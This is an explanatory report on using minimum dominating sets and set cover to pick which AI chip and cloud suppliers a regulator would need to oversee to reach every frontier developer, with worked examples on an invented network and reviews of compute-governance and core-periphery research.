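# Minimum dominating sets as a rule for choosing which AI chip and cloud suppliers to regulate

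## Why oversight of AI developers might run through chip and cloud suppliers

In graph theory, a minimum dominating set is the smallest group of nodes in a network such that every other node is linked to at least one member of the group. A government could use this idea to decide which companies in the AI industry to regulate. If the nodes are companies and the links run from suppliers to their customers, a handful of suppliers might between them serve every frontier developer, meaning every organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. A regulator that placed duties on those suppliers would reach every frontier developer through them, without supervising each one directly.

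AI chip and cloud suppliers provide compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Policy researchers began to argue in detail for regulating AI through compute in 2023 and 2024, and the case for the minimum dominating set rule starts from their work.

### How compute reaches a developer

Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting it in response. Thousands of specialised chips, wired together in a data centre, do this work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing power behind notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on larger clusters, which is why so few organisations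 can train the most advanced models. Finished models also need computing power to run, and running them takes up more of the available chips than training does.

The supply chain begins with a chip vendor such as Nvidia, which designs the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich economies, the chips then go into server racks, data centre operators install the racks and supply them with power and networking, and cloud companies sell AI developers access to them. A company that rents out computing on AI chips is a compute provider, whether it is a giant such as Amazon Web Services or a specialist. The OECD also finds that firms are increasingly active at several levels of the chain at once.

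A developer can get compute by owning chips or by renting time on someone else's. Renting is more common, according to Sastry and colleagues. A developer that owns chips usually gets them from a chip vendor, and one that rents usually relies on a compute provider that gets its chips from a vendor.

### Why researchers settled on compute

Building an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because of four of its properties.

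Compute is detectable because large clusters need permits, power lines and very large buildings. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Amazon's cloud business has announced, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Inspectors can find such a building more easily than they can learn which models are inside. For that, they need the owner to monitor and report what customers do.

Computing hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most simply by unplugging it. There is no equivalent way to cut off access to an algorithm. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

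Unlike a research team's talent, compute can be measured. An inspector can count chips, look up how many operations each performs per second, and work out whether a cluster could train a model of a given size.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. When the paper appeared, Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main type of AI chip.

Excludability and quantifiability follow from chips being physical objects. Detectability and concentration depend more on circumstances. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that training spread over many data centres would be harder to detect and that the facts about the supply chain could change. A rule that picks out a few suppliers depends most on concentration, the property that market changes can most easily reduce.

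Most regulation deals with how people use a product, but Sastry and colleagues give a reason to act earlier, when an AI model is being trained. A single copy of a finished model needs relatively little compute to run, and once its developer has published the model or a thief has stolen it, regulators may be unable to find all the copies. Training still requires a large and visible installation, so it offers a better chance to step in. This argument applies only to dangers that come from very large models, and Sastry and colleagues name small specialised systems with dangerous capabilities as a gap. They also warn that regulating compute could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and give the regulator too much power. The nineteen authors disagree about which measures would be desirable.

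### What a supplier could do for a regulator

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to identify customers whose use passes a set threshold. The scheme is modelled on know-your-customer rules in banking, which require banks to establish who their clients are. The threshold would be set in total operations, which providers could measure with little extra work because they already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert into operations. The government would revise the threshold as training became more efficient. For customers above it, a provider would gather identifying information, watch for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile specified by the government. The government could also require the provider to refuse service.

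Egan and Heim preferred oversight through cloud providers to controls on chip sales because a seller cannot recall a chip or control its use once it has left the country, and a buyer can pool many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can shut off access at any time. For the same reason, they opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would reduce American providers' market share while China built up its own capacity or found compute elsewhere.

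Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, widened the proposal into four roles for compute providers:

- As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models from theft and its data centres from attack.
- As a record keeper, it stores high-level information on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- As a verifier, it checks a customer's identity and activities, for example whether a developer has reported a training run that the law requires it to report.
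- As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules, such as a developer without a required licence.

The four are not equally practical. Providers already do much of the first two for their own commercial reasons. They could probably also use billing and basic technical data to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and to estimate the run's size. They could not confirm what data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the developer's code and data. By placing a duty on providers, a regulator could therefore learn that a large run had taken place and who was behind it, but little about whether the resulting model was safe.

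Heim and colleagues give two reasons why it is efficient to put such duties on the provider. One provider typically serves several AI companies, and it can identify the few that matter by how much compute they use. However, some AI companies run their own data centres and could avoid the scheme by claiming that their computing is internal and that they are nobody's customer. To prevent this, Heim and colleagues would count in-house compute as provision like any other.

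### How the proposals have fared

Early objections were mostly legal and diplomatic. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) asked who would do the verifying, how they would keep the information secure and whether companies would tolerate it. They also quoted a complaint by France's AI Commission that US measures reinforced American dominance. They thought the main obstacle was political and that the technology could be made to work.

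The basic approach still had defenders in 2025. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) again tied regulatory scrutiny to compute, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and then only once or twice a year. It proposed that companies report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), from Vanderbilt University, described a $600 billion market dominated by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, and listed know-your-customer duties and restrictions on foreign ownership among the regulatory options. Egan's emphasis had shifted somewhat by then. Egan's 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges the United States to promote and secure its lead in compute through partnerships abroad, according to the think tank's summary (CNAS, 2025).

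By mid-2026 the central proposal had not been adopted. CNAS (2026) stated in June that American cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers, although both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed know-your-customer rules, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. An export control did take effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule is meant to keep American technology from those companies rather than to oversee frontier developers at home.

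Critics in 2026 have focused on whether providers can do the work required of them. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects providers to do most of the vetting of users, which would raise their costs and might push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. Customers can also hide behind shell companies or spread a training run over several clusters. Even so, Tan thinks Washington will eventually need some restriction on cloud access if it keeps trying to hold back China's AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects more generally that existing policies assume technical abilities nobody has demonstrated.

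Some also object on privacy grounds. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, for the view that know-your-customer rules in the cloud conflict with privacy regimes. This objection seems stronger against screening every cloud customer than against screening only frontier developers. Heim and colleagues noted that the customers they had in mind are a small number of corporations, and that European data protection law mainly protects individuals.

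### The targeting rule and its six premises

This work explains why a regulator might act through suppliers, but it offers much less guidance on which suppliers to choose. Heim and colleagues would target every provider capable of hosting frontier-scale work. The rule examined in this report would regulate only the smallest set of chip vendors and compute providers such that every frontier developer buys from at least one of them.

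Nobody seems to have published a minimum dominating set for AI suppliers. A December 2026 search of the preprint server arXiv found no papers that apply dominating sets, or the closely related problem of set cover, to these suppliers. The search did not cover the wider web, so an analysis may exist elsewhere.

In the closest work, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations and other actors from more than 13,000 public documents. They ranked the actors by several measures of centrality and looked for chokepoints by counting each actor's links to communities other than its own. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic ranked highest. A regulator could not simply adopt that list, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the developers it wants to reach. Two highly ranked suppliers may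 also serve the same customers, in which case regulating the second adds no coverage. The rule needs suppliers whose customer lists complement one another.

It also needs six things to be true.

1. Every frontier developer depends on an outside supplier. If a developer's corporate group owns its data centres and designs its chips, there may be no outside vendor or provider to regulate. Counting in-house compute as provision, as Heim and colleagues suggest, closes the gap only by regulating the developer's own group.

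2. A few identifiable suppliers serve them all. Concentration upstream makes this plausible, but the regulator also has to know who buys from whom, and Cen and colleagues warn that public documents leave out private deals.

3. A duty on a supplier acts on the developer downstream. Here the two kinds of supplier differ a good deal. A compute provider can suspend a customer today, while a chip vendor has little hold over chips that it delivered last year.

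4. One regulated supplier per developer is enough. Anthropic was already working with both Amazon and Google when Heim and colleagues wrote. If only one of a developer's providers keeps records, the regulator sees only part of its compute, and a training run split between two providers might stay under the threshold at each. Egan and Heim wanted providers to work together partly to prevent this kind of evasion.

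5. The regulator has authority over the chosen suppliers. The smallest set may include a company in another country. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that when countries act alone they leave gaps between jurisdictions, and that circumvention tends to happen there.

6. Developers do not change suppliers to escape. The rule takes the network as it stands on the day of the calculation, yet regulation itself gives developers a reason to alter it. Heim and colleagues expected AI work to migrate to more lenient jurisdictions unless many countries adopted their scheme together.

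## Minimum dominating sets and the version that fits suppliers and developers

A graph consists of nodes and links between pairs of nodes. Two linked nodes are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. A set of nodes is a dominating set if every node in the graph is in the set or has a neighbour in it. Every graph has at least one, because the set of all its nodes qualifies, so the difficulty is finding a small one. A minimum dominating set has the fewest nodes possible, and its size is called the domination number, written γ(G) for a graph G.

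A small invented network shows how the idea applies to compute. It has five suppliers, A to E, and seven frontier developers, 1 to 7. A link means the developer buys compute from the supplier. Supplier A serves developers 1, 2, 3 and 4. B serves 3, 4 and 5. C and D each serve 5 and 6. E serves only developer 7.

### Why the textbook problem does not quite fit

A minimum dominating set of the whole network, suppliers and developers together, has four members, so the domination number is four. Supplier A covers itself and developers 1 to 4, and either supplier E or developer 7 covers both E and 7. No single node covers all of the remaining nodes (B, C, D, 5 and 6), so the set needs two more members. Leaving A out would mean choosing both developer 1 and developer 2 instead, which brings the total to five.

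One minimum dominating set consists of suppliers A, C and E and developer 5. The three suppliers reach all seven developers. Developer 5 is included only because suppliers B and D would otherwise have no neighbour in the set. Including it doesn't help the regulator, which aims to reach developers and can leave some suppliers alone.

The textbook problem also allows developers in the set. The network has eight minimum dominating sets, and each contains developer 5 or developer 6. Half of them use developer 7 in place of E, which would mean regulating that developer directly. A dominating set of only suppliers would need all five, because no two suppliers in this network are neighbours.

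Graph theorists have a version of the problem without these faults, usually called red–blue domination. *Red Domination in Perfect Elimination Bipartite Graphs* (Abbas, 2022) describes it on a bipartite graph, where the nodes fall into two groups, red and blue, and links run only between the groups. The task is to choose as few nodes as possible from one group so that every node in the other has a chosen neighbour. Abbas mentions a railway application, finding a small set of stations that covers all the trains.

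The regulator chooses among suppliers to reach developers. A set of suppliers is a cover if every developer buys from at least one of them, and the regulator wants a minimum cover. This version leaves out links between suppliers, such as a chip vendor's sales to a cloud company, but a version with directed links can include them.

As Abbas notes, this problem is the same as set cover. Given a set of elements and a collection of its subsets, the goal is to find the fewest subsets that together contain every element. In the invented network, the elements are the seven developers, and each supplier is represented by the subset of developers it serves.

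### The cover as an integer program

An integer program asks for whole-number values that minimise or maximise a sum while satisfying a list of linear constraints. To write the regulator's problem this way, give each supplier a variable that equals 1 if the regulator chooses it and 0 if not. With a standing for supplier A, b for supplier B and so on, the problem is to minimise a + b + c + d + e subject to these constraints:

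- a ≥ 1, for developers 1 and 2
- a + b ≥ 1, for developers 3 and 4
- b + c + d ≥ 1, for developer 5
- c + d ≥ 1, for developer 6
- e ≥ 1, for developer 7

The integer program for a real network likewise has one variable for each supplier and one constraint for each developer, which requires the variables of that developer's suppliers to add up to at least 1. Ishitsuka, Akutsu and Nacher (2017), in *Critical controllability analysis of directed biological networks using efficient graph reduction*, write out ordinary domination as an integer program with a variable and a constraint for every node. Deleting the developers' variables and the suppliers' constraints turns their program into the regulator's version.

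The rule assumes that every developer has an outside supplier. If a developer has none, its constraint becomes 0 ≥ 1 and the program has no solution, however many suppliers the regulator is willing to take on. The program can also represent limits on the regulator's authority. *Paying for Fractional Error* (Amiri, Siebertz and Wawrzyniak, 2026) studies a general covering problem in which each demand has its own list of allowed candidates and each candidate has a cost. A regulator with no power over supplier D would remove D from every list and could still choose A, C and E. If it had no power over A, no allowed supplier would cover developers 1 and 2, so no cover would exist.

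### Solving the invented network by hand

Solvers usually shrink a covering problem with a few simple rules before they search. *Optimization Techniques for Solving the Minimum Red–Blue Separating Set Problem* (2026), which looks for the fewest words that distinguish human from AI-written text, describes four such rules. They come from UzL, a program that won a track of the 2025 PACE algorithms contest for hitting set, a problem equivalent to set cover. Two of the rules are enough here. If a developer has only one supplier, the regulator must choose that supplier. If all of one supplier's customers also buy from a second supplier, the regulator can ignore the first.

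Developers 1 and 2 buy only from A, and developer 7 buys only from E, so the cover must include A and E. Together they reach developers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, leaving 5 and 6. C and D each serve both, so either one completes the cover. The regulator can ignore B because it serves 5 but not 6. The minimum is three suppliers, and the only covers of that size are {A, C, E} and {A, D, E}.

Two suppliers can't be enough. Developer 1 buys only from A, developer 6 only from C and D, and developer 7 only from E. No two of these developers share a supplier, so any cover needs at least three suppliers. When a proof like this exists, a regulator could publish it, and anyone with the customer lists could check it by hand.

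The rule for ignoring suppliers can hide equally good choices. C and D have the same customers, so a solver may discard D, find {A, C, E} and stop. This is a correct minimum cover, but the output doesn't show that {A, D, E} is also one.

### Suppliers in every minimum cover, in some and in none

Researchers who study the control of biological networks ran into the same difficulty. They use minimum dominating sets to find a few molecules from which an outside intervention could steer a whole network, but a network often has many minimum sets. Nacher and Akutsu (2014), in *Analysis of critical and redundant nodes*, sorted nodes into three classes. A node is critical if it belongs to every minimum set, intermittent if it belongs to some but not all, and redundant if it belongs to none. According to Ishitsuka and colleagues, the idea of sorting nodes into classes first arose in a different approach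 to network control.

In the invented network, A and E are critical, C and D are intermittent and B is redundant. A regulator can test a supplier by solving the problem again, once with the supplier forbidden and once with it required. Forbidding a critical supplier makes the minimum larger or, as with A, leaves no cover at all. Requiring a redundant supplier also makes the minimum larger. With B in the set, the regulator still needs A, E and one of C and D, for a total of four. C is intermittent because neither forbidding nor requiring it changes the minimum.

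Someya, Akutsu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring criticality in control of complex biological networks*, replace the three classes with a score for each node, which is the share of all minimum sets that contain it. A and E score 1, C and D score 0.5, and B scores 0. The score helps most when there are many minimum sets, because some intermittent nodes then appear in nearly all of them and others in hardly any.

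The number of critical suppliers in a large network depends on its structure. Kagami, Akutsu and colleagues (2015), in *Determining Associations between Human Diseases and non-coding RNAs with Critical Roles*, solved a two-sided problem of the same form as the regulator's. In a network of 3,894 RNA molecules and 5,783 proteins, with almost 93,000 interactions between them, they looked for the fewest RNA molecules that would reach every protein. The minimum was 371. Of the RNA molecules, 335 were critical, 140 were intermittent and 3,419 were redundant. Every minimum set therefore shared the 335 critical molecules, about nine-tenths of its members, and differed only in which 36 of the 140 intermittent ones it included. AI suppliers may not follow this pattern, but the result shows that a problem can have many solutions that share most of their members.

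The names of the classes can mislead. B is called redundant because it never helps to keep the number of regulated suppliers down, but it has more frontier customers than any supplier except A. Critical suppliers are not always irreplaceable, either. A and E are irreplaceable because each has customers who buy from nobody else. Now suppose that developers 1 and 2 each signed an extra contract with a different small new supplier. Without A, the regulator would need five suppliers: both newcomers, B, E and one of C and D. A would still belong to every minimum cover, but only because reaching its customers without it would take more suppliers, and the regulator could no longer say that it had no alternative to regulating A.

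### Justifying a choice between equals

If the regulator chooses {A, C, E}, supplier C can object that it bears the new duties while D, which has the same frontier customers, does not. D may win business from C as a result. The regulator cannot use the calculation to answer this objection, because C and D are equal on the calculation's only criterion. A and E have weaker grounds to complain, since the regulator cannot reach some developers without them.

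Ties of this kind could be common. Abbas proves that if no developer has more than d suppliers and the smallest cover has k members, there are at most dᵏ minimum covers. The cover must include at least one of any given developer's suppliers, which leaves at most d options. A developer that this choice has not reached again leaves at most d options, and so on until the cover has k members. In the invented network d and k are both 3, so the limit is 3³, or 27, far above the actual two. Abbas also describes networks that come close to the limit. They have separate clusters of developers, each with several interchangeable suppliers, so every cluster multiplies the number of minimum covers.

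In *Module control of network analysis in psychopathology*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) listed every minimum dominating set in a real network whose nodes were 37 questionnaire items on mental health, answered by 2,773 university students. They found 27 minimum sets. One item belonged to all of them, 23 belonged to some and 13 to none. A researcher who ran a solver once would have seen only one set and might have treated all its members as equally necessary.

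A regulator could avoid that mistake by publishing the classes along with the chosen set, but it would still have to settle the tie between C and D. It could announce a further criterion in advance, such as the cost of compliance or the amount of compute each supplier provides, and add it to the program as a weight. Or it could regulate both, which raises the total from three to four, removes D's advantage over C and gives developers 5 and 6 a second regulated supplier. When the numbers are this small, regulating both seems better, because one extra company adds little to the regulator's work and an arbitrary distinction between competitors is hard to defend.

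### The greedy algorithm

The best-known shortcut for set cover is the greedy algorithm. At each step it picks the supplier that serves the most developers not yet reached, and it stops when every developer has been reached. In the invented network it starts with A, which serves four developers. C and D would then each add two more, while B and E would add only one, so it picks C or D next. It finishes with E, which completes a minimum cover.

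The algorithm can also do worse. Suppose a sixth supplier, F, served developers 2, 3, 4 and 5. F and A would tie at four customers each. If the algorithm took F, developers 1, 6 and 7 would remain, and no supplier serves more than one of them. The algorithm would need three more picks and end with four suppliers, although A, C and E would still cover every developer.

There is a limit to how many suppliers the greedy algorithm can pick. Suppose there are n developers and the minimum cover has k suppliers. At any stage, those k suppliers together reach every uncovered developer, so at least one of them serves at least 1/k of the uncovered developers. The greedy pick serves at least as many, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of them uncovered. After t steps, at most n(1 − 1/k)ᵗ developers are uncovered. This bound falls below one by the time t reaches k times the natural logarithm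 of n, and since the number of uncovered developers is a whole number, it must then be zero. With 20 developers and a minimum of three suppliers, the algorithm never picks more than nine.

This guarantee is logarithmic, meaning that the worst possible ratio between the size of the greedy set and the minimum grows with the logarithm of the network's size. For large networks, this is about the best guarantee any fast method can have. *Dominating Scale-Free Networks Using Generalized Probabilistic Methods* (Molnár, Derzsy and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that finding an approximation with a better than logarithmic guarantee is NP-hard.

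The greedy order could be useful even to a regulator that has already found the minimum. If the regulator can start supervising suppliers only one at a time, choosing A and then C lets it reach six of the seven developers after two steps.

### Why NP-hardness matters little here

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for a large family of other problems, including many that researchers have tried and failed for decades to solve quickly. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved that none does.

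The regulator's problem is NP-hard too. *How Hard Is It to Impact the Impact of Your Paper?* (2026) restates this for red–blue domination and adds that the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of chosen nodes. Roughly, this means that even when only a few nodes are needed, probably no general method is much faster than trying combinations of that size.

For a few dozen suppliers, however, trying every combination is practical. Five suppliers have 32 possible combinations, and 20 have about a million. To find out whether five or fewer of 40 suppliers could form a cover, the regulator would have to check about 760,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Sorting the suppliers into critical, intermittent and redundant takes a few dozen more runs.

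Integer programming solvers can handle far larger networks. Kagami and colleagues report finding exact solutions within a few seconds for networks of more than 100,000 nodes. Ishitsuka and colleagues classified the nodes of some artificial networks with 65,000 nodes, but they stress that the worst case still takes exponential time. Their networks had a few very well connected nodes, which makes the problem easier.

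Some instances are hard to solve. *FrontierCO* (2025), a benchmark for machine learning solvers, draws its minimum dominating set tests from the 2025 PACE contest. It uses the instances on which the commercial solver Gurobi had the widest gap, after an hour, between its best solution and the best lower bound it had proved. In the work on separating human from AI text, *Optimization Techniques for Solving the Minimum Red–Blue Separating Set Problem* describes standard instances with between 10,800 and 72,750 constraints. The simple rules would probably leave most of those constraints in place. The regulator's problem is much smaller, because it has one constraint per frontier developer and there are few such developers.

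Accurate customer lists matter much more than a fast solver. If developer 7 had a private contract with C that the regulator did not know about, A and C alone would be a cover, and the regulator would be supervising E unnecessarily. Listing a contract that had already expired would be worse, because the published cover might leave a developer with no regulated supplier.

### Market share and centrality as alternatives

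The obvious alternative is to regulate the largest suppliers. Ranked by number of frontier customers, the top three in the invented network are A, B and either C or D, and they miss developer 7. Because E ranks last, a regulator working down the list would have to regulate all five suppliers to cover every developer. B adds only one developer to those A covers, since A already serves two of B's three customers.

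Choosing the largest suppliers also falls short when the regulator can regulate only two. A and B, the two largest, reach five developers, while A and C reach six. Ranking suppliers by revenue or by compute sold would have the same weakness.

Network scientists have more refined ways of ranking nodes, known as centrality measures. The survey *Network modeling methods for precision medicine* (Nushi, Popescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a centrality measure as any function that gives each node a number. Degree centrality is the number of neighbours. Closeness centrality is 1 divided by the sum of a node's distances to all the others, where distance is the number of links on the shortest path. Closeness centrality can't rank the nodes in the invented network, because no path joins E and developer 7 to the rest. Every node is therefore infinitely far from some other node, and every score is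 zero.

Betweenness centrality does give usable scores. To score a node, it takes each pair of other nodes, finds the fraction of the shortest paths between them that run through that node, and adds up these fractions. The table lists each supplier's score, its number of customers, and the share of minimum covers that include it.

| Supplier | Frontier customers | Betweenness | Share of minimum covers |
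|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 15.5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 20.5 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B has the highest betweenness in the whole network but belongs to no minimum cover, while E has the lowest and belongs to both. B scores well because it is the only connection between A's customers and those of C and D. But a duty on a supplier affects that supplier's direct customers, so a long path through B from developer 1 to developer 6 doesn't change which developers the regulator reaches. Betweenness might be more relevant if the worry were disturbances spreading from company to company.

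Pan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their data. A question about suicide was the only questionnaire item that belonged to every minimum set, yet it had the lowest centrality scores because it stood apart from the main network. Like supplier E, it had to be in the set because nothing else could reach it. The item with the most links was not among the five that appeared most often in the minimum sets.

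Larger tests also found that ranking nodes by degree usually works poorly. Molnár and colleagues built dominating sets by taking nodes in order of degree, and compared them with other methods on artificial and real networks. The greedy algorithm did far better, as did a method that picked nodes at random, with a well-chosen probability, and then added every node that was neither picked nor linked to a picked node. They concluded that the practical use of degree-ranked sets is "very limited", except in networks where well-connected nodes link mainly to poorly connected ones. A network with a few dominant hubs may be one of these exceptions.

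Degree was more useful when Molnár and colleagues used it to choose only the first nodes. They took every node above a certain degree, then added any nodes that these did not reach, and the resulting sets were sometimes almost as small as the greedy ones. A regulator could do the same by starting with the suppliers that have the most frontier customers and then looking for developers that none of them serves. Molnár and colleagues designed their methods for people who do not have a full map of the network, because such maps can be expensive to obtain. A regulator can likewise often estimate market share without seeing any contracts. But to find the developers that the largest suppliers miss, it would still need to know where each developer buys its compute.

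## Core–periphery structure and whether a few hubs reach everyone

A network has a core–periphery structure when a small, well-connected group sits at the centre and everyone else deals mainly with that group. If the AI supply network has this structure, a regulator might be able to reach every developer by regulating the core companies. It would then only have to identify those companies and would not need customer lists, which are hard to get. In some models of core–periphery networks, a small core does reach everyone, but only under conditions that AI suppliers and developers may not meet.

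### What makes a group of nodes a core

*Models of core/periphery structures* (Borgatti and Everett, 1999) formalised a loose idea from social network analysis as a dense core surrounded by a periphery whose members have few or no links to one another. *A Comprehensive Review of Core-Periphery and Community Detection Paradigms* (Ansari and Pawanesh, 2025) gives a strict definition in which every two core nodes are neighbours, no two peripheral nodes are, and every node has at least one neighbour in the other group.

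A core that meets this last condition is a dominating set by definition. But real networks seldom fit the whole definition, so detection methods look for the closest division into core and periphery. A peripheral node with no neighbour in the core worsens the match slightly but does not rule the division out. Ansari and Pawanesh add that researchers have not agreed on a definition and that detection methods rest on conflicting assumptions. They cite work by Gallagher and colleagues in which common methods often split the same network differently.

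In a looser model, which Papachristou (2021) attributes to Zhang, Martin and Newman in *Sublinear Domination and Core-periphery Networks*, links are probabilistic. Two core nodes link with probability p_CC, a core node and a peripheral node with probability p_CP, and two peripheral nodes with probability p_PP, where p_CC is the largest and p_PP the smallest.

In this model, if the core has k members and links form independently, a peripheral node has no core neighbour with probability (1 − p_CP)ᵏ. With ten core members and p_CP = 0.3, that probability is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the core would fail to reach around three nodes in a periphery of 100. Raising p_CC adds links between core members but does not help them reach more of the periphery.

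### Dense cores that miss nodes and scattered sets that reach them all

Suppose suppliers A, B, C and D in the previous section's invented network start renting spare capacity from one another, so that all six possible links among them exist. These four now look like a textbook core. They have 11 of the 32 possible links to the other eight nodes, or 34 per cent. Those eight have only one of the 28 possible links among themselves, between supplier E and developer 7. The densities fall in the order that the block model requires, yet the core reaches neither E nor developer 7. The minimum cover is still A, E and either C or D.

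Without those contracts, the cover {A, C, E} reaches every developer, yet it would score zero on any measure of how tightly its members are connected.

Cores in larger networks can miss nodes too. *Core-Periphery in Networks* (Avin, Lotker and colleagues, 2018) defines a core by four axioms. The first, "dominance", requires the core to have at least roughly as many links to the periphery as the periphery has internally. The second requires the core to have at least roughly as many internal links as links to the periphery. The core must also be a minimal set with these two properties, and it must be denser than the network as a whole. Because dominance depends only on the number of links, a core can satisfy it without being linked to every node in the periphery.

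One example is a network of 139 Marvel superheroes, linked if they often appeared in the same comics. The core has 27 members, and about 72 per cent of the possible links among them exist, compared with 4 per cent in the periphery. The core and periphery are joined by 425 links, an average of nearly four for each of the 112 peripheral characters. Most of these characters are linked to the core, but some are not.

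A core in this sense can also be larger than a regulator needs. Avin and colleagues prove that it must have at least on the order of √m members, where m is the number of links in the network. If one supplier served 100 customers who had no other links, √m would be 10, but that supplier alone would reach every customer.

### A model in which a small core does reach everyone

Papachristou set out to build a simple random network whose core is also a dominating set. The model starts from a tree that serves only to rank the nodes, with prestige falling as height increases. One node sits at the top, at height 0. Below it are b nodes at height 1, each with b nodes below it at height 2, and so on down to height H.

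Every pair of nodes then links at random, with probability c^(−1−m), where m is the smaller of their two heights and c is a constant between 1 and b. The final graph contains only these random links, not the branches of the tree. Since m is the smaller height, the probability depends only on the more prestigious node of the pair. With b = 3 and c = 2, the top node links to any other node with probability 1/2, regardless of that node's height. A node at height 1 links to any node at its own height or below with probability 1/4, and a node at height 2 does so with probability 1/8.

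The table shows why the top levels dominate by giving the chance, for b = 3 and c = 2, that a node near the bottom has no neighbour in the levels above.

| Height | Nodes at this height | Chance of a link to each | Expected links to this height | Chance of no link to this height or any above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 21% |
| 2 | 9 | 1/8 | 1.1 | 6.3% |
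| 3 | 27 | 1/16 | 1.7 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 81 | 1/32 | 2.5 | 0.08% |
| 5 | 243 | 1/64 | 3.8 | 0.002% |
| 6 | 729 | 1/128 | 5.7 | 0.000006% |

Moving down one level multiplies the number of nodes by b and divides the chance of each link by c, so the expected number of links to a level grows by a factor of b/c, here 1.5, at every step. For this number to grow, c has to be smaller than b. Each level is then harder to miss than the one before, and the chance of missing all of them falls extremely fast as levels are added.

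Papachristou next bounds the chance that the core misses any node, which can't exceed the expected number of missed nodes. A tree of height 10 has 88,573 nodes. The top seven levels contain 1,093 of them, about 1.2 per cent, and the expected number of nodes they miss is 0.005. So there is a better than 99 per cent chance that they dominate the whole network. In a tree of height 15, with 21.5 million nodes, one more level is enough, which gives a core of 3,280 nodes, or 0.015 per cent of the network. In general the number of levels needed grows only with the logarithm of H. The core's share of the network therefore shrinks towards zero as the network grows, which is what "sublinear" means in the paper's title.

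In the basic model, the top node is as likely to link to a bottom node as to another core member, so the core is not especially dense. Papachristou reproduces the block model's ordering by replacing c with two constants, which makes links within the core more likely. The core still dominates in that version because of its links to the periphery, as in the block model.

The theorem describes very large networks, so it is less reassuring for a regulator dealing with a small one. A tree of height 3 has 40 nodes, which is closer to the number of frontier developers and their suppliers. Its top three levels contain 13 nodes, a third of the network, and each of the other 27 nodes has a 6.3 per cent chance of having no link to them. The chance that all 27 are linked to at least one of the 13, making those 13 a dominating set, is only about one in six.

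The network also becomes denser as it grows. A bottom node has on average about four links in the tree of height 3, about 85 at height 10, and about 656 at height 15. A core can easily reach nodes that have hundreds of neighbours, but no frontier developer buys compute from hundreds of suppliers.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that links form independently. The chance of missing the whole core shrinks so quickly because the calculation multiplies separate chances of missing each core node. But a developer may have no links to any large supplier for a single reason, such as an exclusive contract with a specialist or a policy of building its own chips and data centres. Adding more large suppliers to the regulated set would not reach that developer.

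### What the fits to real networks show

Papachristou also fitted the model to nine real networks. The fitting method sorts the nodes by number of links, then puts the best-connected node at the top, the next b nodes at height 1, and so on. It tries different values of b and keeps the one that makes the observed links most likely. A node's prestige in a fitted network is therefore its rank by number of links.

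For each network, Papachristou asked how many nodes must be taken in this order to dominate 80 per cent of the network. Papachristou gives the results as exponents, where an exponent p in a network of n nodes means a set of nᵖ nodes. The table converts some of these exponents into counts, using the reported network sizes.

| Network | Nodes | Exponent for 80% coverage | Nodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
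| Trade in metals between countries, 1994 | 76 | at most 0.16 | 2 |
| Hiring between US computer science departments | 205 | at most 0.16 | about 2 |
| Links between political blogs | 852 | 0.27 | about 6 |
| Airline routes between airports | about 7,200 | 0.61 | about 225 |
| London Underground | 315 | 0.75 | about 75 |

The networks range from trade, where two countries reach 80 per cent of the network, to the Underground, where doing so takes nearly a quarter of the stations. Few stations have more than a handful of neighbours, so no small group can reach most of the others. Papachristou lists 270 links for the 315 stations, too few to join them into one network, which makes the Underground look harder to dominate than it is. AI suppliers include large hubs, as the trade network does, but frontier developers may each have few links, like Underground stations.

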